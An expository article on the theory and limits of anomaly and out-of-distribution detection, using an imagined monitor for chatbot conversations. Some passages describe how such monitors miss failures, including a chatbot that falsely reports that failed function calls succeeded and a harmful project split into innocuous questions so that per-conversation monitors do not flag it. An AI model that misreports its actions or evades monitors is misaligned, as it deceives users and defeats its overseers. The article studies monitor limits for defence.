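# Detecting unforeseen inputs versus recognising known kinds of novelty: what anomaly detection can and cannot guarantee

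## What it means to detect something nobody foresaw

Anomaly detection is the task of finding cases, or groups of cases, that are in some way unusual and do not fit the general patterns of the majority of the data. This is how Foorthuis (2020) defines anomalies in *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies*, and the definition does not require them to be harmful. Banks use anomaly detection to pick out fraudulent payments, factories to find defective parts, and network administrators to notice intruders. Foorthuis traces the subject to Bernoulli in 1777. For most of the time since then, statisticians mainly wanted to know whether to reject extreme observations that would spoil an analysis. Anomalies did not become important as signals of intrusion and other unwanted behaviour until the late 1980s.

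Machine learning researchers usually define novelty relative to a model's training data. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the normal training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that the training data lack, as when a system trained only on food images receives a picture of a cat. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when sketches replace photographs. The survey also lists five research fields (anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, OOD detection and outlier detection) that have much the same goal but slightly different definitions, and that have developed largely in isolation.

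Much of the interest in anomaly detection comes from the hope that it may catch problems nobody foresaw. A classifier trained on examples of problems covers the kinds its makers knew about, whereas an anomaly detector learns only what normal data look like and needs no such examples.

Consider an imaginary company that runs a chatbot and uses an automatic monitor to check every conversation, a million a day. The monitor's components are real. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) combines two of them: a guard model, which is a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which measures how far a conversation departs from the training data. The company knows some of the ways its chatbot can go wrong and would like the monitor to catch the others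 too.

### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A detector gives each input a single number, the score, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen. The score might be the distance between a model's internal representation of the conversation and its representations of ordinary conversations, or it might be perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. Suppose that the company tries its monitor on 10,000 ordinary conversations and 200 jailbreaks (prompts written to get a chatbot past its safety training), with these invented results:

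| Score | Ordinary conversations | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 150 |
| Middle | 900 | 30 |
| Low | 9,000 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 |

If only high scores raise an alarm, the monitor flags 100 of the 10,000 ordinary conversations. Its false positive rate, the share of normal inputs that it flags, is 1%. It also flags 150 of the 200 jailbreaks, so its recall (the share of anomalies of a given kind that it flags, which statisticians call power) is 75%. Lowering the threshold to include middle scores raises recall to 90% and the false positive rate to 10%. With a million conversations a day, nearly all of them ordinary, this would increase daily false alarms from about 10,000 to about 100,000.

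Researchers often want a figure that does not depend on the threshold, and the usual one is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counting half. In the table, a high-scoring jailbreak beats or ties with an ordinary conversation with probability 0.99 + 0.01/2 = 0.995. For a middle-scoring jailbreak the figure is 0.945, and for a low-scoring one 0.45. Weighting these by the shares of jailbreaks in each row gives

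AUROC = 0.75 × 0.995 + 0.15 × 0.945 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.933.

A detector that scores at random gets an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a model can reach high accuracy by always guessing the more common class. If 100 of the day's million conversations were harmful, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time. But different tables can yield an AUROC of 0.933 with very different recall at a false positive rate of 1%, which matters because the company has to run its monitor at one particular threshold.

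Papers differ in which class they count as positive. Many papers on images treat normal inputs as the positive class, so their "false positive rate at 95%" is the share of anomalies that a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of normal inputs.

### The usual test

Hendrycks and Gimpel also set the pattern for how researchers test such detectors. They trained a neural network to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Such a network assigns each class a probability, and they used the highest of these as the score, expecting it to be lower for unfamiliar images. They then took photographs from SUN, a separate dataset of 397 kinds of scene, and treated them as abnormal. They measured how well the score separated the two collections and got an AUROC of 95%.

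That percentage depends on both the detector and the abnormal data chosen to test it. A network they trained on handwritten digits reached 96% against handwritten characters from other alphabets but only 85% against characters from typefaces. They also trained a network to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*. Using the same score, they detected words from tweets with an AUROC of 80% and words from blogs with one of 61%, not far above chance. They attributed the gap to style, since blogs read more like newspapers than tweets do.

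The datasets have grown since 2016, but the procedure is largely the same. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which the normal images come from ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs, and the abnormal ones come from four other collections (iNaturalist, SUN, Texture and Places). Some researchers now grade the abnormal data by difficulty. For a detector trained on CIFAR-10, the survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) gives CIFAR-100 as a "near" test, because its classes are new but similar, and handwritten digits as a "far" one. Researchers also filter the abnormal collections to make sure that no image belongs to a normal class. This makes the measurement more accurate, but it also means that somebody has already identified what the supposedly unknown images show.

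Yang and colleagues concede that the "open world" of this research is usually not completely open. They give the example of a detector for everything that is not a hotdog. Its designers would typically test it on realistic photographs of other things, assuming that it won't be given sketches.

### Three tasks under one name

People who say that a detector "finds anomalies" may have any of three tasks in mind.

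- *Recognising kinds seen in training.* The company collects jailbreaks, trains a guard model on them, and wants it to flag further jailbreaks of the same sort.
- *Flagging known kinds withheld from training.* The company has examples of some failure but keeps them out of the training data, and uses them only to test the monitor.
- *Flagging kinds that nobody had in mind.* A conversation goes wrong in a way that neither the builders nor the testers of the monitor had considered.

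Feng and colleagues give an example of a kind of input withheld from training. In their training data, every call the chatbot makes to an external function (to add an item to a to-do list, say) succeeds, and the conversation is labelled "safe". In one of their test sets, calls fail and the chatbot tells the user that they succeeded. A guard model may have learned from its training data that conversations with function calls are safe, and so fail to flag the lie. An OOD detector might flag the conversation simply because the error message is unlike anything in the training data.

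Surveys often classify detectors by their training data instead. In *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*, Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) call a method supervised if it learns from labelled anomalies as well as normal data, semi-supervised if it adds unlabelled, possibly contaminated data to its normal examples, and unsupervised if it uses no labels for anomalies. These categories don't specify which anomalies the detector will be tested on. An unsupervised detector has seen no anomalies, but any AUROC its designers report is for anomalies they chose. It is also easy to turn a withheld kind of anomaly into a seen one. The survey describes researchers who found that their unsupervised score did not work well on all types of OOD data, so they trained a detector on some OOD samples. This improved the results considerably, but for the kinds that supplied those samples, the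 task had become recognition.

A developer can measure a detector's recall in advance for kinds of anomaly seen in training and for kinds withheld from it, but not for kinds that nobody had in mind. Recall is the fraction of anomalies of a given kind that the detector flags, so measuring it requires someone to obtain examples of that kind and recognise them as anomalies. Once that person has chosen the examples for a test, their kind is foreseen.

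The company could try to get round this in two ways. It could bring in outsiders to attack the monitor, who might well use methods its builders had never considered. That is a harder test than the builders would set themselves, but it still covers only what the outsiders could think of. Or the company could have people read a random sample of live conversations. This can reveal failures nobody had imagined, so it is useful for estimating what a deployed monitor misses. But the monitor is already in use by then, and a kind of failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not be in the sample.

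Researchers therefore use withheld kinds of failure as stand-ins for unforeseen ones. Feng and colleagues explain that they excluded known failures from their own monitors' training data because commercial guard models have already learned from vast safety datasets, and finding several failures new to those models would be a research project in itself. Developers would also probably train such failures out of the next generation of models, which would soon make the test outdated. The approach is sensible, but applying its results to unforeseen failures means assuming that they resemble the withheld ones in whatever respect the detector measures, and the test cannot check this. Caution is warranted because the guard models had low recall on many of the withheld kinds, and theorists have proved that no detector does well against every possible departure from normal data.

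### Unforeseen by whom?

A description of an input as unforeseen should specify who failed to foresee it. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, define an unknown as a gap in a particular person's knowledge. They define the possible ways of filling that gap relative to a whole community, as everything that anyone in it could conceive of. In their roulette example, a gambler who has met only the European wheel, with pockets numbered 0 to 36, has never imagined the outcome 00, although it is routine on an American wheel.

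For the chatbot monitor, this gives at least three cases. An input may be new relative to the training data but belong to a kind the monitor's designers know well, as is true of every withheld kind. It may be new to the designers but known to other people, like a jailbreak that circulates on a forum the company does not read. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, calls these "unknown knowns", and the obvious remedy is to ask more people. Or the input may be new to everyone, in which case asking more people will not help.

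Aven also counts events as surprises if people considered them but judged them too improbable to matter. Faulkner and colleagues give a similar example of a gambler who rules out the number 12 because it has just come up three times in a row. Developers who discussed a failure and dismissed it did literally foresee it, but their monitor may be no better at detecting it than if they had never thought of it.

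Even "new relative to the training data" can be ambiguous, because developers train modern models in stages. A language model first learns from a very large body of general text (pretraining), then from a smaller, chosen set of examples that shape its behaviour (post-training). Some of the failures that Feng and colleagues withheld from post-training do appear in pretraining. They argue that this matters little because models acquire most of their safety behaviour in post-training, and they cite the poor performance of their guard models as support. The problem is harder to dismiss for images. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research, notes that pretrained models may already have seen images similar to those in existing tests, which would inflate results on those tests.

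### "Unknown unknowns" in machine learning

Engineers knew the phrase "unknown unknowns" in the 1950s, and Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made it famous in 2002. In machine learning it acquired a narrower meaning. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, considered a firm that uses a classifier to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. If the classifier labels such a page harmless, the firm will usually never find out. Searching for these misses at random is impractical because fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech. If the classifier errs on 5% of each class, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss, and would also find about 1,000 false alarms.

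The standard remedy was to check the pages on which the classifier was least certain. Attenberg and colleagues called the errors found there "known unknowns", because the low confidence already gives a warning. They called errors made with high confidence "unknown unknowns". To find these, they paid people on the internet up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the classifier, and paid more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake. Of the pages submitted for the hate-speech classifier, 27% were errors, compared with 9% in an ordinary check that sampled pages across all levels of confidence. A new model could learn to recognise the errors, which suggests that they followed patterns and that the original classifier had missed whole regions of its subject.

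Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) adopted this definition in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* and illustrated it with images of dogs and cats. If all the dogs in the training images are black and all the cats are white or brown, colour separates the two classes perfectly, and a classifier may learn to rely on it and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then classify a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

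The white dog is both a confident error and a kind of input missing from the training data, but either can occur without the other. A classifier can be confidently wrong about an input from the distribution it learned from, and an input from outside that distribution need not cause an error. For example, Feng and colleagues include 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, which are far from their training data but which a monitor should not stop. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore treat detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as separate problems, although they try the same score on both.

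A chatbot monitor that flags conversations only when its guard model is unsure cannot catch the model's confident errors, and it may also miss very strange inputs. *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), a survey of systems that must cope with new classes, states that "Uncertain is not unknown". When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%.

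The white dog also shows that the machine-learning term has little to do with human foresight, since anyone could have predicted that a white dog would turn up eventually. Later authors use the term in different ways. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, applies it to aspects of the world that a system's models do not capture, which is closer to Rumsfeld's meaning. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, and Google Research (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, still use it for high-confidence mistakes.

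Research on open-set recognition, in which a classifier must sort familiar classes and reject unfamiliar ones, uses another vocabulary. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) divides classes into four groups. Known known classes have labelled training examples. Known unknown classes appear in training only as negative examples, such as miscellaneous background. Unknown known classes have no training examples, but the system has some description of them. Unknown unknown classes have neither examples nor a description. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines this usage with the one about confidence, describing unknown unknowns as instances of unexplored classes for which the prediction is generally overconfident and false. The open-set definition, though, refers only to what was available in training. In a typical open-set experiment, as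 Yang and colleagues describe it, researchers train a classifier on six of the ten handwritten digits and use the other four as the unknown unknown classes.

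## Stating which inputs the detector must catch

The company that runs the chatbot can't skip this step, even though it wants a monitor for failures that nobody has thought of. It doesn't have to list those failures, but it does have to say how they would differ from ordinary conversations. Once somebody has set a detector's threshold, the detector accepts some inputs, unless it flags everything. If a failure only ever produces conversations that the monitor accepts, the monitor's recall for that failure is zero.

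A realistic failure can consist entirely of inputs that the detector accepts. Suppose someone breaks a harmful project into a hundred innocuous questions and asks each one in a separate conversation. Other customers ask the same questions for their own reasons. A monitor that judges one conversation at a time can't flag this person's questions without also flagging everyone else's.

### Chance performance with exact knowledge of normal data

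*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a more general result. It treats OOD detection as a statistical test on a single input. The null hypothesis is that the input came from P, the distribution of normal data, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution Q. The score may be any function of the input and may use the true P, so the result does not depend on errors in estimating P.

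Their Proposition 1 requires only that different inputs sometimes share a score. (More exactly, for a set of scores that normal data produce with positive probability, the score does not determine the input.) Under this condition there are distributions Q, different from P, for which the detector's recall equals its false positive rate at every threshold. Its AUROC is then 0.5, the same as that of a detector that raises alarms at random.

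An example with four possible inputs shows how this happens. The detector scores inputs by how improbable they are under the normal source and flags those that score above a threshold, in this case c and d.

| Input | Probability under the normal source | Probability under the abnormal source | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.8 | No |
| b | 0.4 | 0 | No |
| c | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| d | 0.1 | 0 | Yes |

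The false positive rate is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the recall is 0.2 + 0 = 0.2. The only other thresholds flag everything or nothing. More normal data would not help, because the detector already uses the exact probabilities. The two rates are equal because a and b have the same score, as do c and d. The abnormal source moves probability from b to a and from d to c, which leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. The general proof also keeps the frequency of every score and shifts probability among inputs with the same score.

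A one-to-one score, which gives each input a different number, would not meet the condition. In practice, a detector reduces a whole image or conversation to one number, and many inputs get the same or nearly the same number. Even a one-to-one score does not protect against sources that produce only inputs the detector accepts, since that argument applies to any fixed threshold.

If the company knew the abnormal source in this example, it could do better. The most powerful test compares an input's probability under the two sources, which here means flagging a and c. That catches every anomaly at a false positive rate of 0.5 and raises the AUROC to 0.75. But the same detector would miss every anomaly from a source that gave b a probability of 0.8 and d 0.2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that every score gains recall on some sources by losing it on others, so comparing scores makes sense only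 after somebody has specified which abnormal sources matter.

They also give a continuous example. Points come from a standard two-dimensional normal distribution, and the score is the density at each point, which depends only on the distance from the centre. An abnormal source moves each point onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. The densities are unchanged, so the detector performs at chance, although anyone who plotted a few dozen of the abnormal points would see the line. This suggests looking at many inputs together. The company could compare each week's conversations with the previous week's and perhaps notice a shift, but only if the abnormal conversations were common enough to affect the totals, and it would still have to work out which ones to stop.

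Proposition 1 is an existence result. It shows that no detector has a guarantee against every source, but not that real failures resemble these rather contrived sources.

### Sources that overlap

One natural restriction is to consider only abnormal sources that never produce a normal input. Zhang and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that if the abnormal source has a positive probability of producing an input in the support of the normal distribution (roughly, the set of inputs it can produce), every test has a positive probability of error. Some inputs could then have come from either source, so the detector will sometimes be wrong however it classifies them.

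The error may be small. Zhang and colleagues used an image generator called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, as the normal source, so they knew the true density of every image. The abnormal source was photographs of celebrities. Glow assigns every one of these faces a positive density, so the supports overlap, but the true density still separated the two sources with an AUROC of 0.96. They then deliberately undertrained a smaller copy on 40,000 images generated by the original. The copy was a worse model of the normal data but reached an AUROC of 0.98, because its errors happened to lower the density of the faces more than that of the normal images. So when the supports overlap, a better model of the normal data can be a worse detector.

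Overlap also makes the best decision depend on how common anomalies are. In the example with four inputs, suppose that 10% of all inputs are abnormal. The probability of a normal *a* is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and that of an abnormal *a* is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so it is better to accept *a*. If half of all inputs are abnormal, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40, so it is better to flag *a*. Normal training data contain no information about the proportion of abnormal inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this dependence to prove that no algorithm can learn OOD detection for all possible pairs of normal and abnormal sources, unless the set of detectors it can choose from is trivial.

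### Exact knowledge and finite samples

If the supports are disjoint, so that no input can come from both sources, a detector needs only exact knowledge of the normal distribution. It can flag every input whose normal probability is zero and never make a mistake. People sometimes have this knowledge because they made the rules. If a firm permits payments only to fifty registered suppliers, a payment to anyone else is abnormal by definition, and the firm can catch it without foreseeing the recipient.

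The chatbot company has no such list. It has samples of ordinary conversations, and even a very good estimate of their distribution may be useless for detection. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a normal source that produces a million different inputs with equal probability and an abnormal source that produces 10,000 others. Suppose a model of the normal data assigns 1% of its probability to the abnormal inputs, spread evenly. Each abnormal input then has a probability of 0.01/10,000 = 0.000001, while each normal input has a probability of 0.99/1,000,000 = 0.00000099. Every abnormal input is more probable under the model than every normal one, so the AUROC is zero, even though 99% of what the model generates is normal. Some real generative models assign higher likelihoods to unrelated images than to images like their training data, and Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures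 to similar estimation errors.

A different method of estimation might avoid this particular mistake. Whether any method can succeed is a question about learnability. The usual measure of success is the risk, or overall error rate. If a proportion α of inputs is abnormal,

risk = (1 − α) × false positive rate + α × (1 − recall).

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two standards of learnability. In both, a developer specifies a family of possible pairs of normal and abnormal sources, and the algorithm receives samples from the normal source only. OOD detection is uniformly learnable for the family if, for any tolerances ε and δ, there is a number of samples N(ε, δ) from which the algorithm will, for every pair and with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a detector whose risk is within ε of the lowest possible.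 It is non-uniformly learnable if some algorithm always stops eventually and achieves the same accuracy with the same probability, but the number of samples it needs may depend on the pair and has no common limit. If detection were uniformly learnable, the company could work out how many conversations it needed before collecting any, but if it were only non-uniformly learnable, the company would have to keep collecting until the algorithm stopped.

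Fang and colleagues use a definition much like the uniform one. They prove that disjoint supports are not enough to make OOD detection learnable when the class of detectors has finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, and there is no limit on how many inputs the detectors may accept. In ordinary classification, by contrast, finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability. They also prove a similar theorem for AUROC. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, they find that OOD detection with disjoint supports is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

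Digital images satisfy that last condition, but only in a formal sense. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take about 10^7398 forms. This number matters because of the no-free-lunch theorem for OOD detection, which Garov and Chaudhuri prove as follows. They take 3N possible inputs and choose 2N at random to be normal and the other N to be abnormal. An algorithm receives N normal samples, so at least N normal inputs are missing from the sample, and the algorithm cannot distinguish them from the N abnormal ones. If the detector accepts everything missing from the sample, it misses every anomaly and has a risk of α. If it flags everything missing, it flags at least half of the normal inputs, and its risk is at least (1 − α)/2. No compromise guarantees a risk below the smaller of these two numbers.

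When anomalies make up less than a third of the inputs, the smaller number is α, which is also the risk of a monitor that never raises an alarm. The theorem rules out uniform learnability whenever the family allows arbitrarily large sets of inputs to be split in every possible way and probability to shift freely within the supports. For the small colour images, it means no algorithm can guarantee a low risk for every disjoint pair of sources until it has received about a third as many samples as there are possible images.

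Even under the weaker standard of non-uniform learnability, assuming disjoint supports does not make anomaly detection learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri consider training samples spread evenly between 0 and 1. The normal source might cover the whole interval, or it might leave out a gap too narrow for the samples to reveal, while the abnormal source produces a single number inside that gap. To be safe against every such gap, the detector would have to flag almost every number that is not in the sample. If there is no gap, that means flagging almost all normal inputs. They show that no algorithm can keep its expected risk below α(1 − α) for every disjoint pair. If 10% of inputs are abnormal, this bound is 9%, compared with a risk of 10% for a monitor that never raises an alarm. A variant of the argument also disproved a conjecture Fang and colleagues published in 2022.

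### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Stronger assumptions change the picture. Garov and Chaudhuri go through several and establish which of the two standards each one supports.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | If the normal support also has bounded width |
| Disjoint supports, and either source has a smooth density | Yes | If the normal support also has bounded width |
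| Disjoint supports and a convex normal support | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| As in the previous row, and the normal source has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with bounded width |

In most of their positive results, the detector accepts an input only if, given the samples, no abnormal source in the family could have produced it. Each assumption, together with the samples, determines a region that is safe to accept. If the company assumes only that the supports are disjoint, this region contains only the training samples, so the monitor flags every new conversation that does not exactly repeat one of them.

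If the normal and abnormal supports are at least a distance τ apart, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training sample. No abnormal input lies that close, so recall is 100% however few samples there are, and the false positive rate falls as more samples cover more of the normal support. The detector only compares distances. The developer needs to know τ but doesn't need examples of anomalies.

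A smoothness assumption replaces the fixed distance with a limit on how abruptly a density can change (Hölder continuity with known constants). If the abnormal density is zero at every normal input and can rise only gradually, very little abnormal probability lies close to the training samples, so the detector can safely accept small regions around them. If the normal density is smooth instead, it must fall towards zero near any abnormal input, so the detector can accept only the regions where training samples are dense. Smoothness allows the two sources to be arbitrarily close. Fang and colleagues had called it an open question whether such nearby sources can be detected, and smoothness provides one set of conditions under which they can. However, an abnormal source that repeats a single jailbreak word for word has no smooth density, so in that case the normal density would have to be smooth.

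Convexity means that any point on the straight line between two normal inputs is also normal. The detector can then accept the convex hull of the samples, the smallest convex region that contains them all. This works well on a line but can fail badly in two dimensions. Suppose the normal inputs fill a disc but nearly all of their probability lies on its edge. The convex hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the edge only at the sampled points, so nearly every new normal input falls outside it. Requiring the normal source to have a density rules this out, because the edge then has no probability. But the density may still be concentrated so close to the edge that no fixed number of samples is enough for every case. There is also no obvious reason for convexity to hold for conversations. If a model represents each conversation as a list of numbers, the average of the lists for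 a refund request and a poem need not correspond to anything normal.

Bounded width makes it possible to state the number of samples in advance, because a bounded region divides into a finite number of small ones. Suppose that the normal support is at most R wide, in d dimensions, and lies more than τ from any abnormal input. Garov and Chaudhuri divide a ball around it into cubes whose diagonal is τ, so that one training sample in a cube makes the whole cube safe to accept. They need fewer than

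M = (2√d × R/τ)^d

cubes. Cubes with a probability below ε/M can be ignored, since together they contribute at most ε to the false positive rate. The chance that N samples all miss some particular cube above that limit is at most exp(−εN/M), and adding up these chances over all the cubes shows that N = (M/ε) ln(M/δ) samples suffice. (The paper prints ε instead of δ inside the logarithm.)

The difficulty is the exponent d. If the normal support is five times as wide as τ, and the company wants a false positive rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the formula gives these figures:

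| Dimensions | Cubes | Sufficient samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 166,000 |
| 10 | 10^15 | 4 × 10^18 |
| 100 | 10^200 | 5 × 10^204 |

At a million conversations a day, the company would need about ten billion years to collect the samples for ten dimensions, and language models represent text in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The formula gives a generous upper limit, because only cubes containing normal data count, and real data may well occupy only a few of them. Without some such assumption, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a ball five times as wide as τ has room for more than 10^39 points that are all at least τ apart, and by the no-free-lunch argument an algorithm would need about a third as many samples as there are points.

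Fang and colleagues reach the related conclusion that nobody should expect one algorithm to work universally. They suppose that the normal data follow one of a finite number of distributions and that the input space is bounded. Detection is then learnable for a given family of abnormal sources exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single detector can come close to the best possible result both on the normal data and on every source in the family. So a developer who had narrowed down the normal data this far would still have to choose the family of abnormal sources carefully.

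### Whether real data satisfy the assumptions

Detectors often do well on benchmarks despite these theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real distributions, particularly those in the benchmarks, may have the properties that make detection learnable. They expect normal and abnormal data to be separated when the two differ in meaning or style, or when a suitably trained neural network has converted them into its internal representation. Fang and colleagues likewise argue that detection is learnable for images when the abnormal ones have clearly different labels and styles. This is a reasonable explanation of past results, although Garov and Chaudhuri concede that their theory still does not fully explain success across such a variety of applications.

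The explanation is less useful for predicting what will happen with an unforeseen source. The company could measure the distance between its ordinary conversations and its 200 jailbreaks. A very small distance would refute the assumption of separation for those jailbreaks, and a large one would support it. But the company cannot measure the distance to a failure that nobody has thought of. Some of the assumptions, such as bounded width, concern only the normal data, and the company can look for violations of these in fresh ordinary conversations. But every positive result in the table also requires disjoint supports, which depends on the unforeseen source as well as the normal data. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption untestable, though they consider it plausible for pairs of image datasets like CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, since nobody would expect to find a house number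 in CIFAR-10 however large it grew.

Sometimes there is a reason to expect separation even without data. When the chatbot in Feng and colleagues' example lies about a failed function call, the error message gives a distance-based detector something to pick up. If the call had succeeded and the chatbot had misreported what the call did, the lie would be much the same, but there would be no error message. An argument for separation therefore has to refer to some trace that the failure will leave, so the company can make one only for failures it can at least partly describe.

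Garov and Chaudhuri also note that their theorems concern the worst case, as if an adversary chose the pair of sources after seeing the algorithm. Nobody selects benchmarks this way, and they suspect that an average-case analysis would be more favourable. They also suggest that a batch of unlabelled inputs from use could help, for example by showing how common anomalies are. Both ideas seem worth pursuing, but averaging over possible failures requires somebody to say how likely each failure is, which is itself a statement about what the detector must catch. The worst case is also plausible for a chatbot, since people who write jailbreaks have every reason to make them look ordinary.

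### Unfamiliar, harmful or wrongly handled

The theorems concern inputs from a different source, but a company may not care where an input came from. An input is unfamiliar if it is unlike the training data. It is harmful if letting it through would cause damage. It is wrongly handled if a particular model gives the wrong output for it. These properties often occur separately. A request for a poison recipe in plain English is harmful but familiar to guard models, and a chatbot that refuses it has handled it correctly. An everyday question about refunds is familiar and harmless, but the chatbot may still misstate the refund period.

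*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers of safety-critical systems have often chosen the wrong target for runtime monitors. It argues that a monitor's purpose is to discard unsafe predictions before they cause a catastrophe, so monitors should be judged by how many incorrect predictions they discard, not by how well they recognise inputs that differ from the training data. The paper calls the task of identifying incorrect predictions out-of-model-scope detection.

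An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that a model receives 900 familiar inputs and gets 45 of them wrong, and receives 100 unfamiliar inputs and gets 40 of them wrong. Two monitors each flag 100 inputs:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs flagged (of 100) | 100 | 50 |
| Familiar inputs flagged (of 900) | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs flagged (of 85) | 40 | 60 |
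| Correct outputs flagged (of 915) | 60 | 40 |

Monitor A recognises unfamiliar inputs perfectly but misses more than half of the model's errors. Monitor B has a mediocre score on the usual test but catches more errors and interrupts fewer correct outputs.

Guérin and colleagues found both of the problems in this example in extensive experiments on popular datasets, reported in the 2023 conference version. Very good results at OOD detection can give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on OOD detection does not identify the one that is best at detecting errors. They also found that removing the training examples that the model gets wrong helps produce better monitors. This makes sense, because developers usually treat the whole training set as an example of what the monitor should accept. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds for such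 monitors, adopts the same target and notes that classifiers often misclassify some of their training examples.

Researchers working on camera-based aircraft landing have adopted the idea, though not always with the same meaning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is acceptably accurate, and treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for finding the model's errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses almost the same term for a property of the model's internal representation. There, an input is out of scope if the representation lacks the features on which the model's predictions have been shown to depend. The concern is with images that look valid and lead to a confident output even though those features are missing. Such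 a monitor could reject a correct prediction, so its target differs from that of a monitor that looks for errors.

The argument for judging monitors by errors is strong for familiar inputs. A developer can label a sample of ordinary inputs, find the ones the model got wrong and measure how many of them the monitor flags. Judging by errors helps less for unforeseen inputs, because nobody has examples of them to label and a model may get one of two similar inputs right and the other wrong. The result also applies to only one model, so the developer has to repeat the evaluation after retraining it. And sometimes people are looking for unfamiliar inputs rather than errors, as when an astronomer searches a survey for a new type of object.

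The choice is even harder for a chatbot, because many conversations have no single correct reply and two models could be at fault. The chatbot may give a harmful answer, or the guard model may label a harmful answer safe. A company that mainly wants to prevent harm could reasonably choose harmful replies as its target and use unfamiliarity as one clue among several. It would then count an alarm on one of Feng and colleagues' harmless Swahili conversations as a false positive, whereas a company that had chosen unfamiliarity would count it as a success.

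## Choosing what the detector measures

A company that chooses to detect unfamiliar conversations still has to decide in what respect they must be unfamiliar. It could compare conversations by vocabulary, topic, length, language or what the customer is trying to do, and each comparison would single out different conversations. The company cannot avoid this choice by giving every respect the same weight, as Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969 in a result known as the ugly duckling theorem.

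In the theorem, a property is any way of dividing objects into those that have it and those that don't. Suppose that conversations A and B are questions about refunds and C is a jailbreak. There are eight possible properties, one for each group that could share it: none of them, A, B, C, A and B, A and C, B and C, or all three. A and B agree on four of the eight, because they both have two and both lack two. The other two pairs also agree on four. "Is about refunds" covers A and B, but "arrived after noon" may cover B and C, and the theorem gives both properties equal weight. With n objects there are 2^n properties, and any two objects agree on exactly half of them, so every pair is equally similar and no object stands out from the rest.

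In practice nobody gives all properties equal weight. The theorem shows that judgements of similarity depend on the weights, which somebody has to supply. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) points out that a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse if stripes are given enough weight. The designer of a detector may set these weights without noticing, by choosing a file format, a model or a training task.

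### Density and the choice of coordinates

One natural score is the density p(x) of normal data at an input x. A density detector flags x when −log p(x) is high, meaning that normal data are sparse around x. But density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it depends on the coordinates used to record the data. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that density can therefore rank inputs badly even when the model of normal data is perfect.

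The argument starts from the standard formula for a change of coordinates. If a single number x has density p(x), and f is a smooth, invertible function, then the density at f(x) is p(x)/|f′(x)|, where f′ is the slope of f. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it brings them closer together.

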